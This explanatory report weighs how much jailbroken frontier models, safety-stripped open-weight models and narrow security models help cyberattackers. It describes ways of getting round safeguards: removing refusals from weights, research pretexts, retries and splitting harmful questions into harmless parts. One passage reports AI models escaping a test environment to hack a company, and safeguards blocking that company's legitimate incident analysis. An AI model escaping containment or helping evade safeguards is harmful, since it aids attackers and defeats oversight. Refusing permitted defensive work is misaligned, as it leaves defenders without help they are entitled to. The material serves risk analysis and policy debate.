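# How much specialised and safety-stripped AI models add for attackers over jailbroken frontier models

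## The kinds of model compared, and what counts as uplift

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can find software flaws, write code to exploit them and operate the tools that security professionals use. Because these abilities also help people who break into computer systems, developers train their models to decline requests that look like preparation for an attack. Those who run a model as an online service can also monitor it for abuse. An attacker can try to jailbreak a leading commercial model, using prompts that get around its safeguards, download a model and remove its safeguards, or use a smaller model that someone has trained for attack work. How much the downloaded and specialised models add for someone who could already try the commercial one is disputed. The answer matters for deciding whether developers should publish their most capable models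 and where protections help. Most of the evidence concerns cyberattacks, though some of the methods for weighing it come from research on biological weapons.

### Four routes to a willing model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most are closed, meaning that people can use them only through the developer's own service, where the developer can monitor requests and ban users. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are public. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber abilities of both kinds since 2023. The most capable model in its tests has consistently been closed, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026.

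An attacker may need a jailbreak to get help from a closed model. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, without changing the model. The attacker can then use a frontier model's abilities, but the model still runs on the developer's computers, where the developer can monitor its use.

A safety-stripped model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses requests. People who share or sell such models also call them "uncensored" or "abliterated". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts potential users into four tiers, from ordinary users who modify nothing to actors with a developer's resources. A professional team can strip a model once and re-release it, so even an attacker in the lowest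 tier can download the result. Hardware remains an obstacle, because the largest open-weight models need a great deal of computing power just to run.

A narrow model is one, usually small, with extra training in a single field, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). It may run on modest hardware.

Some attackers buy a tool instead of building one. The tool may be a wrapper, a service that passes requests to someone else's model with added instructions, often under a new name. The name of a criminal product such as WormGPT is therefore a poor guide to which model it uses. A wrapper can save its customers trouble, but its capabilities come from the underlying model, and if that model is closed, its developer can still cut off the wrapper's access.

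### Two changes under one word

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples or tasks. It can remove refusals or add skill, so a claim that criminals have "a fine-tuned model" could mean either. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) distinguished anti-refusal training from domain-specific capability training. They tried both on gpt-oss, an open-weight model that their employer, OpenAI, was about to release.

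This separation matters because a before-and-after score alone cannot show whether a gain came from removing refusals or from new skill. On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so much of the later gain came from compliance. On the cyber tests, the released model never refused, so any improvement had to come from new skill.

A model can be both specialised and less restricted. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) describes a closed model that OpenAI fine-tuned to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled software, an ability the standard version lacked. OpenAI offers it through trusted access, a scheme that gives vetted users a less restricted model. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. In the experiments in *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025), fine-tuning on security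 data increased models' knowledge of the field and made them less resistant to misuse. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models deliberately fine-tuned either for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

### Which safeguards survive a download

Refusal training changes a model's parameters so that it declines harmful requests, and any copy of the parameters includes that change. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that such training modifies surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capabilities in place. A model that declines to write an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not intend) may still be able to write one.

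System-level safeguards are the protections around a hosted model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes what a full set might look like at an imaginary developer. Identity checks make it hard for banned users to return. Classifiers, which are separate models, screen the text of each request and reply. The developer suspends and then bans users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, and reports serious cases to the authorities. It also pays outsiders for new jailbreaks and updates its defences against them every 24 hours.

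Anthropic's June 2026 release shows how separate such protections can be from the model. Fable 5, launched for general use, and Mythos 5, launched for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has safeguards lifted in some areas. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that certain cyber and biology requests to Fable 5 are sent to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The user still gets a reply, but from a model less able to do the dangerous part.

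Almost none of these safeguards still work once a model's weights (its parameters) are published. Monitoring, classifiers and bans depend on control over access, as AISI points out, and anyone running a private copy can leave them out. The developer cannot recall those copies. Refusal training remains, but users can often reverse it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many users will lack the skill or motive to do so, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers.

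Tse and colleagues identify filtering hazardous material out of the training data as a more durable protection. Users cannot reactivate an ability that the model never learned, but they can still supply the missing information through documents or tools. The Frontier Model Forum classes methods that limit what a model knows or can do as largely experimental, and developers do not yet widely use them against offensive cyber abilities.

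### Uplift over what?

Marginal uplift is the extra success that a tool gives an attacker over the best alternative already available. The idea entered the debate on open models through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which asked how far such models raise the risk of misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, write a version of it as a subtraction. For a set of harmful tasks *T*,

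uplift(*T*) = success rate with a strong, guarded model − success rate with a weak, willing model.

Their interest was in what the guarded model adds. Someone who wants to know what a stripped model adds can reverse the two terms.

Measured uplift therefore depends heavily on the baseline, meaning what a person could do without the new model. Brown and colleagues found that internet searches and open-weight models without safety training were enough to solve most tasks in existing safety tests. A new model that solved the same tasks would look dangerous if the baseline were a person with no tools, but it would add almost nothing for someone who already had internet search and older open-weight models.

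Researchers use different baselines. Clymer and colleagues subtract the risk that would exist if the AI assistant had never been deployed. Controlled trials like those the Frontier Model Forum describes compare people who have AI help with people who have, for example, a search engine. Wallace and colleagues compared their modified gpt-oss with other open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals as an upper bound on what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3. The modified gpt-oss performed below o3 overall, which supports the claim that releasing gpt-oss added little for anyone able to jailbreak o3, though gpt-oss could still be of considerable use to an attacker.

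A baseline that includes existing AI also shifts as new models are released. If one safety-stripped model is already in circulation, a slightly better one adds only the difference, and so does the next. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each release can therefore look safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call this build-up a "boiling frog" effect, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises the field for using marginal risk inconsistently. The objection to a shifting baseline is sound when measuring the total danger to society, but the best available alternative is still the right comparison for an attacker choosing between tools today.

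### A three-factor model

A small piece of arithmetic shows why a weaker model can be the better tool:

expected success = share of requests answered × chance that the willing model completes the task × chance of not being cut off first.

Multiplying the first two factors has a precedent in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), which estimates a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" as its rate of compliance with harmful requests times its accuracy on a test of related knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues use this product as a stand-in because they know of no benchmark that pairs realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could itself be a security risk. The third factor covers bans and other interruptions, which affect users of a hosted model but not users of a private copy.

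All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Route | Requests answered | Task completed if willing | Not cut off | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken frontier model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Safety-stripped open-weight model | 1 | 0.12 | 1 | 12% |
| Small narrow model | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 2% |

The frontier model is more than four times as capable as the stripped one but still does worse, because refusals and bans cut its chance of success from 50% to 5%. That chance is answer rate × survival × 0.5, so to match the stripped model's 12%, answer rate × survival must rise from the table's 0.1 to 0.24. If survival stays at 0.5, the jailbreak would have to work on 48% of requests.

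The threshold of 0.24 is the ratio of the two abilities, 0.12 to 0.5. If open-weight models improve until they complete a quarter of tasks, the threshold rises to 0.5 and the closed model becomes harder for an attacker to justify. If frontier models improve faster, the threshold falls. The narrow model does worse here because its training has left it far behind on ability, and its compliance cannot make up for that. The same training might raise a large open-weight model's ability above 0.12.

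The same model gives a different uplift against each baseline. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker succeeds 1% of the time unaided, 2% with web search, and 6% with an ordinary open-weight model that has its refusals intact and answers half of all requests. The stripped model then adds 11 percentage points over working unaided, 10 over web search, 7 over the jailbroken frontier model and 6 over the ordinary open-weight model. The small narrow model adds one point over working unaided and nothing over web search.

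Real answer rates can differ greatly from the 0.2 in the table. Much security work looks the same whether an attacker or a defender does it, and o3 refused only 0.7% of the time on the cyber tests that Wallace and colleagues ran. With an answer rate of 1, the frontier model in the table would reach 25%, twice the stripped model's figure, without a jailbreak. Rerouting of the kind Anthropic uses for Fable 5 lowers the frontier model's figure by reducing the middle factor, because a model less likely to complete the task answers the request.

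### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The model describes a single try, but attackers can try again. If tries are independent, ten with the stripped model succeed at least once 72% of the time, and seven with the small narrow model have a slightly better chance of at least one success than a single try with the stripped model. Retrying helps much less on a closed account, because a ban ends the series. Using the table's numbers, an attacker who continues on one account until a success or a ban succeeds only about 9% of the time. Opening new accounts would improve those odds, which is why identity checks matter.

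Retries can also make refusals almost useless as a safeguard. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, a few more attempts got past the refusals. Retries help less when a model lacks skill, since a model that does not understand a problem may fail it the same way every time. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level security puzzles. They thought a well-resourced group could make that many tries while searching open-source code in private, but that the number would probably deter anyone trying to stay unseen on a live system.

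Attackers can also divide a task into parts that each look harmless. Brown and colleagues tested this with difficult biosecurity questions that safety-trained models refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 3% of the questions when asked directly, but 42% of the sub-questions. GPT-5 answered about 1% and 48%. A weak model that didn't refuse then assembled the final answers. The share of requests a model answers therefore depends partly on how the attacker asks, and attackers can combine the routes that the table presents as alternatives.

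Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful. Suppose a jailbreak works mainly on mild requests. The frontier model might complete 90% of those, raising its score in the table from 5% to 9%, but web search may have been enough for the same tasks. Longer jobs give a monitor more activity to detect, so harder tasks probably also carry a higher risk of a ban. Clymer and colleagues, whose model treats each misuse attempt as independent, say that some of their assumptions are false and argue for choosing cautious values.

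Small losses at each step compound over a long task. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, gives an illustrative example in which each step of a scientific process succeeds 95% of the time with an unguarded model's full detail and 50% of the time with half the detail. If safeguards leave a 60% chance of full detail and a 40% chance of half, each step succeeds 77% of the time. The chance of completing fifty steps in a row then drops from about 8% to about two in a million. The drop could be much smaller for a cyberattack, because an intruder can often see at once whether a step has worked and repeat it if not.

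Harm also depends on more than the success rate per attempt. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) divide cyber risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. They separate efficacy uplift (a better chance of success) from volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (larger or better-defended victims). Across their nine attack scenarios, no single factor accounted for most of the estimated increase in risk. The three-factor model covers only efficacy uplift. If a cheap private model lets a gang try a hundred victims instead of ten, the gang can expect about twelve break-ins instead of one, even if its success rate stays at 12%.

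## Four answers and the argument for each

People disagree about how much specialised and safety-stripped models add mostly because they disagree about which factor matters most. Some hold that ability outweighs other factors, which favours closed frontier models. Others think refusals, logs and bans hinder attackers more than using a weaker model does. Companies that build security models argue that narrow training can make up for smaller size. Sceptics doubt that the choice of model has yet changed how much damage attackers do.

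### General ability decides, and the best models are closed

OpenAI relied on this reasoning when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Even the version its researchers had modified for misuse performed worse than o3 overall, and OpenAI rated o3 below its threshold for high risk in biology and cybersecurity.

The argument works as a general answer only if attacks depend heavily on general ability, such as planning over many steps and recovering from mistakes. It also requires that the most capable models are closed and that attackers can get useful work out of them despite the safeguards.

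Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argued in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, that general ability sets closed models apart. He wrote that the best open-weight models kept pace on important benchmarks but could not match closed models at working reliably as agents in varied situations. He conceded that cybersecurity was a harder case, because an open model might catch up on those specific skills first. In AISI's tests, the strongest models have been closed. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that American companies have the most chips and data, which is a reason to expect that lead to last.

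In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Tom Uren, who writes a security policy newsletter, gives evidence that attackers can use closed models. He describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The two models flagged a total of ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker eventually got help with all ten.

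If that experience is typical, a stripped model has to be very good to be worth the trouble. Suppose a closed model refuses 1% of requests and an attacker loses the account in one job out of ten (both figures are invented). The stripped model is then the better choice only if it can complete more than about 89% as many tasks as the closed model could without refusals or account losses.

This argument depends on the size of the gap in ability, which can shrink quickly. By June 2026, Lambert's *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* described a new model from Z.ai as crossing a threshold he had been watching for. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. His warning is consistent with the decision to release gpt-oss, because the argument for that release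 was that the model trailed o3, and the same argument doesn't apply to a model that nearly matches the frontier. Both positions also suited OpenAI's business, since the company had an open model to release in 2025 and its paid services faced cheap open competitors in 2026.

### A private model frees the attacker from refusals, logs and bans

Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, an essay written shortly after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, that attackers had until then lacked a way to hide their use of frontier models. He says they had to keep opening fake accounts and coaxing the model into helping. Even those who managed both left a record with the developer, which would reveal their methods, goals and targets if anyone later discovered the attack. Saxe thinks this risk helped keep attackers from making full use of AI agents.

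Saxe argues that GLM-5.2 removed the danger because it was the first open-weight model widely accepted as able to carry out long tasks by itself. An attacker could fine-tune it to agree to any request and run it privately on eight high-end Nvidia processors. Compressed versions would need less hardware. Saxe expects a black market to develop in which criminals run such models for other criminals, much as they already trade malware and stolen passwords.

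Saxe cites users who found GLM-5.2 as good as, or nearly as good as, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates it lower, with cyber abilities level with those of Opus 4.6, a model from February. Saxe's argument still holds at that level, because the private model only needs to be good enough to work as a useful long-running agent, and Saxe dates the arrival of such agents to Opus 4.5, which came out the previous November.

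The claim about attackers' motives has less support. Saxe infers that attackers made limited use of agents because they feared exposure, but inexperience or a lack of need could also explain it. One commenter on the essay wondered why malicious users had not adopted DeepSeek's V4 models, which were already powerful, as eagerly as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The commenter suspected that large models were too hard to run privately and that hosting companies might monitor their customers. Black-market hosting would ease the hardware problem, but customers would have to trust a criminal host not to keep logs or lose its servers to the police.

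A private model does not hide everything either. Researchers learned about the hacker in Uren's account from a copy of the working files on a compromised server, where the hacker had also been editing a CV. Running the model privately would not have prevented that mistake.

Anthropic's version of the argument puts more weight on refusals. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, begin with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic says was the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. Anthropic first gave it only to trusted defenders, to give them a head start before other developers reached the same level. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and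 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the weak safeguards "significantly increase" the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they add that defenders can benefit too.

The simulated tests ran no code, as Blanco (2026) notes in *GLM-5.3*, an article for the web host Donweb that cites the news site The Decoder. They measured willingness to help, so the case for greater danger also needs the separate exploit tests and a baseline for comparison. If attackers cannot get comparable help from Claude, their best alternative is an older open-weight model, and GLM-5.3 completed some kinds of exploit that GLM-5.2 never did. If they can, GLM-5.3 adds much less. Simple techniques failed against Claude, but that does not show whether a determined attacker would also fail.

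Uren's hacker did get steady help from an older Claude model. This does not contradict Anthropic's result, because the company may have strengthened its safeguards since, and the hacker's work was more ordinary than building browser exploits. It suggests that a stripped model adds little for jobs a closed model will readily help with, and more for jobs where the closed model's safeguards are strictest.

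Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells access to closed models, and Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #192* that it filed to go public in October 2026. A finding that a cheap rival is dangerous while Claude's safeguards hold is good for sales. CAISI's separate assessment, which Fasano and colleagues cite, gives some outside support for the claim about GLM-5.3's ability, ranking it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Saxe has a smaller visible interest, a newsletter with paid subscriptions.

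### Narrow training adds skill of its own

Builders of security-specific models argue that a specialised model can be a stronger attacker than the largest general one. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, say specialised models have beaten larger general ones in programming and finance. They expect the same in security because general models have seen few records of how professionals test a system step by step, including the many attempts that fail. They argue that training on such records should teach skills that greater size alone does not.

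Dahiya and colleagues work for SuperIntel, which further trained an open model with 80 billion parameters to produce one model for attack and another for defence. They tested the defence model and six frontier models on detecting flawed functions in 150 code samples. The defence model wrongly flagged 9.7% of the sound functions, against 15% to 46% for the frontier models. It scored 0.873 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. The best frontier model, OpenAI's Codex 5.3, scored 0.833. The defence model ran on a single graphics processor.

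In a second test, which was closer to an attack, the researchers built five web applications containing 118 known flaws and had the models probe them without seeing the code. Frontier models found 4% to 8% of the flaws with a simple prompt and 10% to 19% with professional security tools added. Agents that followed a structured testing method detected more than half, a figure the researchers calculated separately for each family of flaws. They conclude that "methodology, not scale, is the primary lever".

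That conclusion supports narrow training less than it appears to. Much of the method was in the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts so it can act as an agent. The researchers ran the same harness with Claude, Gemini 3.1 Pro and their own attack model. An attacker with access to a frontier model could therefore use a good harness without a specialist model.

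Some of the attack model's advantage also came from refusing less often. GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three runs out of five, and the researchers could not get it through the full workflow. Stripping the safeguards from a general model would remove that obstacle without adding any security knowledge. The code-reading test avoids this problem but measures a different skill, since someone who can recognise a flaw may be unable to exploit it.

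SuperIntel would benefit if customers believed they needed specialist models, and its staff built both the models and the web applications for the test. Aisle, a security firm with a similar interest, said publicly in June that its agents were outperforming Mythos in several tests, according to Axios. Its claim is about a whole system of agents, so it too doesn't show how much specialised training contributed.

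GLM-5.3 may be a better example of narrow training, although at 320 billion parameters it is not a small model. Z.ai let it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, and it then scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In its announcement, Z.ai called the cyber capabilities "emergent", which usually suggests a by-product of general progress, and put coding first in the title. Because GLM-5.3 also has broad coding ability, it shows that a developer can combine general strength with security practice, but not whether a small specialist can beat a large generalist. To test that, researchers would have to give both models the same harness, remove refusals from both and see which completes more attacks.

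### Other things limit attackers

Even a large difference between models might have little effect on victims if attackers' main difficulties lie elsewhere. Lambert came close to this position in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* on 6 October 2026. By Blanco's account, Lambert observed that GLM-5.3 had by every measure reached the ability people associated with Mythos, yet more than a month after Z.ai published its weights, there was little public evidence that anything had changed. He inferred that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model, the world would probably have been more or less fine, with more incidents but no sudden jump in harm. He also noted that public reports linked most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models.

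Another limit may be skill at deceiving people, which some crimes depend on. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes Scattered Spider, a loose group that US prosecutors link to more than 100 intrusions and over $100 million in ransom payments. Its key members were skilled at talking IT support staff into resetting security checks. In another case from the same month, a hacker wiped Romania's land registry database after logging in with valid credentials. Uren did not offer either case as evidence about AI, but both show that serious attacks can succeed without a rare exploit.

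Turning a model's output into something useful can also take a lot of work. *GLM-5.3* (noze, 2026) cites CyberGym's report that 759 raw crashes yielded only nine confirmed zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) after people checked them by hand. An attacker who still has to do that checking gains less from a better model than its test score suggests.

Saxe draws a different conclusion from the complexity of cybercrime, arguing that because most criminal operations have no single bottleneck, an agent that helps a little with many tasks could transform them. It could write malware, explore a victim's network and keep up a long romance scam with little supervision. To rebut this argument, a critic would have to show that the remaining human work keeps the whole operation from growing, not just that one task is hard to automate.

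The lack of reported attacks with GLM-5.3 is also weak evidence. A month is a short time, and victims rarely learn which model an attacker used. Closed-model developers can find misuse in their logs and report it, but nobody outside sees what an attacker does with a private copy of an open model. Most public reports would therefore involve closed models even if attackers used both kinds equally. Lambert acknowledged that he had much to learn about the security industry and that it would take years to know the true answer.

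A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in late October, which became known as "Black October", soon tested Lambert's view. In the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, he and his co-host Florian Brand discussed whether they had been wrong about open-weight models, and why cyber experts talked about recent events so differently from AI experts. On 30 October, Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the disclosures marked the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. His best guess was that defenders had sped up their work behind the scenes, and he took reports of strained emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, judged that there had been no major damage because security testers and well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important hacks, but that the world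 was living on "borrowed time".

Those accounts fit the claim that the choice of model had made little difference to harm by the end of October, but they don't show that this held in the following months. Lambert also has a professional stake in open models. On the day he published his essay on GLM-5.2, he released a research paper on openly training agents that work in the command line.

### The same facts can support different policies

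Saxe and Anthropic agree that a capable model without effective safeguards helps attackers, but they disagree about how widely to release the best closed models. Saxe objects that defenders could not get Mythos while attackers could run GLM-5.2 privately. Saxe would accept the risk of some attackers using closed models if wider access helped defenders adopt AI faster. Anthropic defends its limited release of Mythos Preview as a head start for trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities during that time.

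Much of that disagreement is about the value of delay. A restriction that holds for only five months can still protect people if defenders use the time to repair important software. It does less good if attackers already have a good enough open-weight model, or if defenders who needed the restricted model couldn't get it. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model.

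Uren expects restriction to fail in the long run and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He argues that ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model. He wants governments to concentrate on stronger cybersecurity and prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He expects people to strip the safeguards from each new open-weight model and misuse it, but he still opposes an outright American ban on foreign ones.

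Uren's main example is a defender that needed such a model. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the evidence contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Uren too has ties to the industry he covers, since his newsletter carries sponsored interviews, including one connected with an OpenAI security project.

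Other people want controls before release. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* stresses that developers lose control over access once they publish a model's weights. In May 2026 the US administration proposed compulsory vetting of new models, modelled on drug approval, according to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) replied that such controls could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and divert money from repairing vulnerable systems. That objection would stand even if stripped models added a great deal to attackers' capabilities.

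Some reasons for restriction have little to do with attackers. By July American officials were threatening sanctions against Chinese companies that they accused of copying US models. Uren cites a report that leading AI companies or their allies regularly lobby for a ban on open weights. Chinese developers have an interest in staying open, since free models help them win users abroad. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. The complaint seems fair, but these interests don't show which side's claims are true.

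### Facts that would decide between the answers

- **Ability lost on each route.** If jailbreaking a closed model makes it much less accurate while stripping an open-weight model costs little, the case for stripped models grows stronger.
- **Refusals and bans during real attacks.** If attackers can work for weeks on closed accounts without interruption, they gain little from a private copy.
- **The distance between open and closed models.** A large gap on complete attacks, which demand more than most benchmarks do, would favour the view that general ability decides.
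- **Skill gained from narrow training.** The test is whether a specialist beats a stronger general model when both have the same harness and neither refuses.
- **Attackers' choices and reasons.** Saxe's argument predicts that capable attackers will move to private models, and that they will do so to avoid leaving records.
- **Results against real targets.** If people with better models complete no more attacks than people with older tools, something other than the model is holding them back.

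## What bypassing or removing safeguards costs in ability and money

Attackers who jailbreak a model and those who remove its safeguards both want a capable model that will answer harmful requests. The two methods differ in how many such requests the model then answers, how much of its ability it keeps, and how much the method costs.

### Why refusals come off while knowledge stays

Refusal training leaves most of a model's abilities intact partly because it comes late. By then the model has learned most of what it knows from a vast body of text and code, and refusal training uses far less data. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews studies of how this later training changes models internally. One found that a common training method left a model's ability to produce toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass it. Another estimated that the parameters critical to safety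 make up about 3% of the total and are separate from those the model needs for useful work.

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal in 13 chat models depended on a single direction in the models' internal activity, and that removing it suppressed refusals. Researchers still disagree about whether one direction is enough to describe refusal in newer models, but this matters less to an attacker because either way, a small edit can suppress refusals without erasing the model's knowledge.

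Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, found that they could remove a model's refusals for cybersecurity alone and leave its other ethical limits in place. Their experiments included Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, so size did not prevent this kind of edit. A model altered this way might still refuse questions about weapons or drugs, so a general safety test could miss the change.

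### How often each route gets an answer

Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 offer the most direct comparison. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) breaks down the success rates of 64% to 100% that Fasano and colleagues reported. Anthropic tried three techniques 50 times each in a simulated setting. One that needs only ordinary messages worked 64% of the time, and one that needs control over how the model runs worked 92% of the time. A version from which Anthropic had removed the refusals complied every time.

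With only fifty runs, the true rate behind the 64% could plausibly lie anywhere from 50% to 76%. Despite the perfect score, the stripped model still refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests in a separate test, compared with more than 90% for the original.

The finding that these techniques failed against Claude shows only that Claude resisted one simple approach and that hosting a model closes off two others. By Vonk's account, an ordinary customer could try only the message-based technique on Claude, and Claude refused. Anthropic's service doesn't offer the control that the 92% technique needs, and nobody outside the company can edit weights it hasn't published.

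Requests outside cybersecurity show a similar pattern. In a 2026 pilot, the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorism. Each request was a single text message with no jailbreak. The models refused outright 57% of the time. When the testers kept a request's technical content but changed the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Those rates are slightly more than double the 42% achieved with a research pretext, although this compares two stripped models with an average across many different ones.

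Models in the pilot refused requests about familiar dangers more often, rejecting about 80% of those about explosives but complying with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and planning by AI agents. An attacker who needs help only with the latter topics may not need a jailbreak or a safety-stripped model. The two models ranked safest were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, so being open or closed did not determine how well a model's own safeguards worked.

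Stripping also works better on some models than others. Young applied several removal methods to older and newer releases from the same developers, then measured how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused. With the longer-established family of methods, the newer releases' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point below their predecessors' to 37 points above. With a recent alternative, they ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above. One edit left a Gemma 4 model refusing more often than the original. Young gave every method the same limited number of automated trials, so an attacker prepared to spend longer could probably reduce refusals further.

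### The jailbreak tax

A model can answer a forbidden question incorrectly. Researchers struggle to measure this with dangerous questions, because grading the answers takes rare expertise and they usually have no version of the model without refusals to compare against. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models refuse questions whose answers are easy to check.

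They taught or instructed Llama 3.1 models to decline school mathematics or multiple-choice biology. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to sound harmful, so that the model's own safeguards would refuse them. They then applied eight jailbreaks and compared the accuracy of the answers with the accuracy of the same model before it had a reason to refuse:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without refusals − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ accuracy without refusals.

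The formula counts only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so the tax does not measure how often a jailbreak works.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between methods. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of the school problems, and the most damaging jailbreak cut that by 91%, to about 8%. The largest loss in any of the experiments was 92%. Other jailbreaks caused almost no loss, and neither did further training that reversed the refusals. The training result shows that the model still had the knowledge and that the jailbreaks themselves caused the damage. Those that substantially rewrote the request caused the most.

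A jailbreak's success rate did not reliably predict the quality of the answers. Two jailbreaks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26% across the jailbreaks tested. In one example, a model correctly calculated the difference between two workers' earnings in a harmless story about cargo. Given the same problem in a story about drug smuggling, the jailbroken model gave a detailed explanation but answered 7 kilograms instead of 20.

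Newer models seem to lose much less ability when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), using five sets of questions about biology and other sciences. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, given the most time to reason, lost 7.7%.

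Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for more capable models when they compared Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The results may differ because the studies used different kinds of jailbreak. Many in the later study disguised the text, and weaker Claude models often failed because they could not read the disguised question. A stronger model can overcome that problem, but it may not be able to recover what is lost when a jailbreak garbles the question itself.

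The 7.7% average probably understates the loss in a cyberattack. Across the Claude models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the questions that demanded the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that mainly tested recall. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. An intrusion is more like that task than like an exam. However, AgentHarm, an earlier test of harmful agent tasks that Nikolić and colleagues discuss, found little loss, though it used only one jailbreak.

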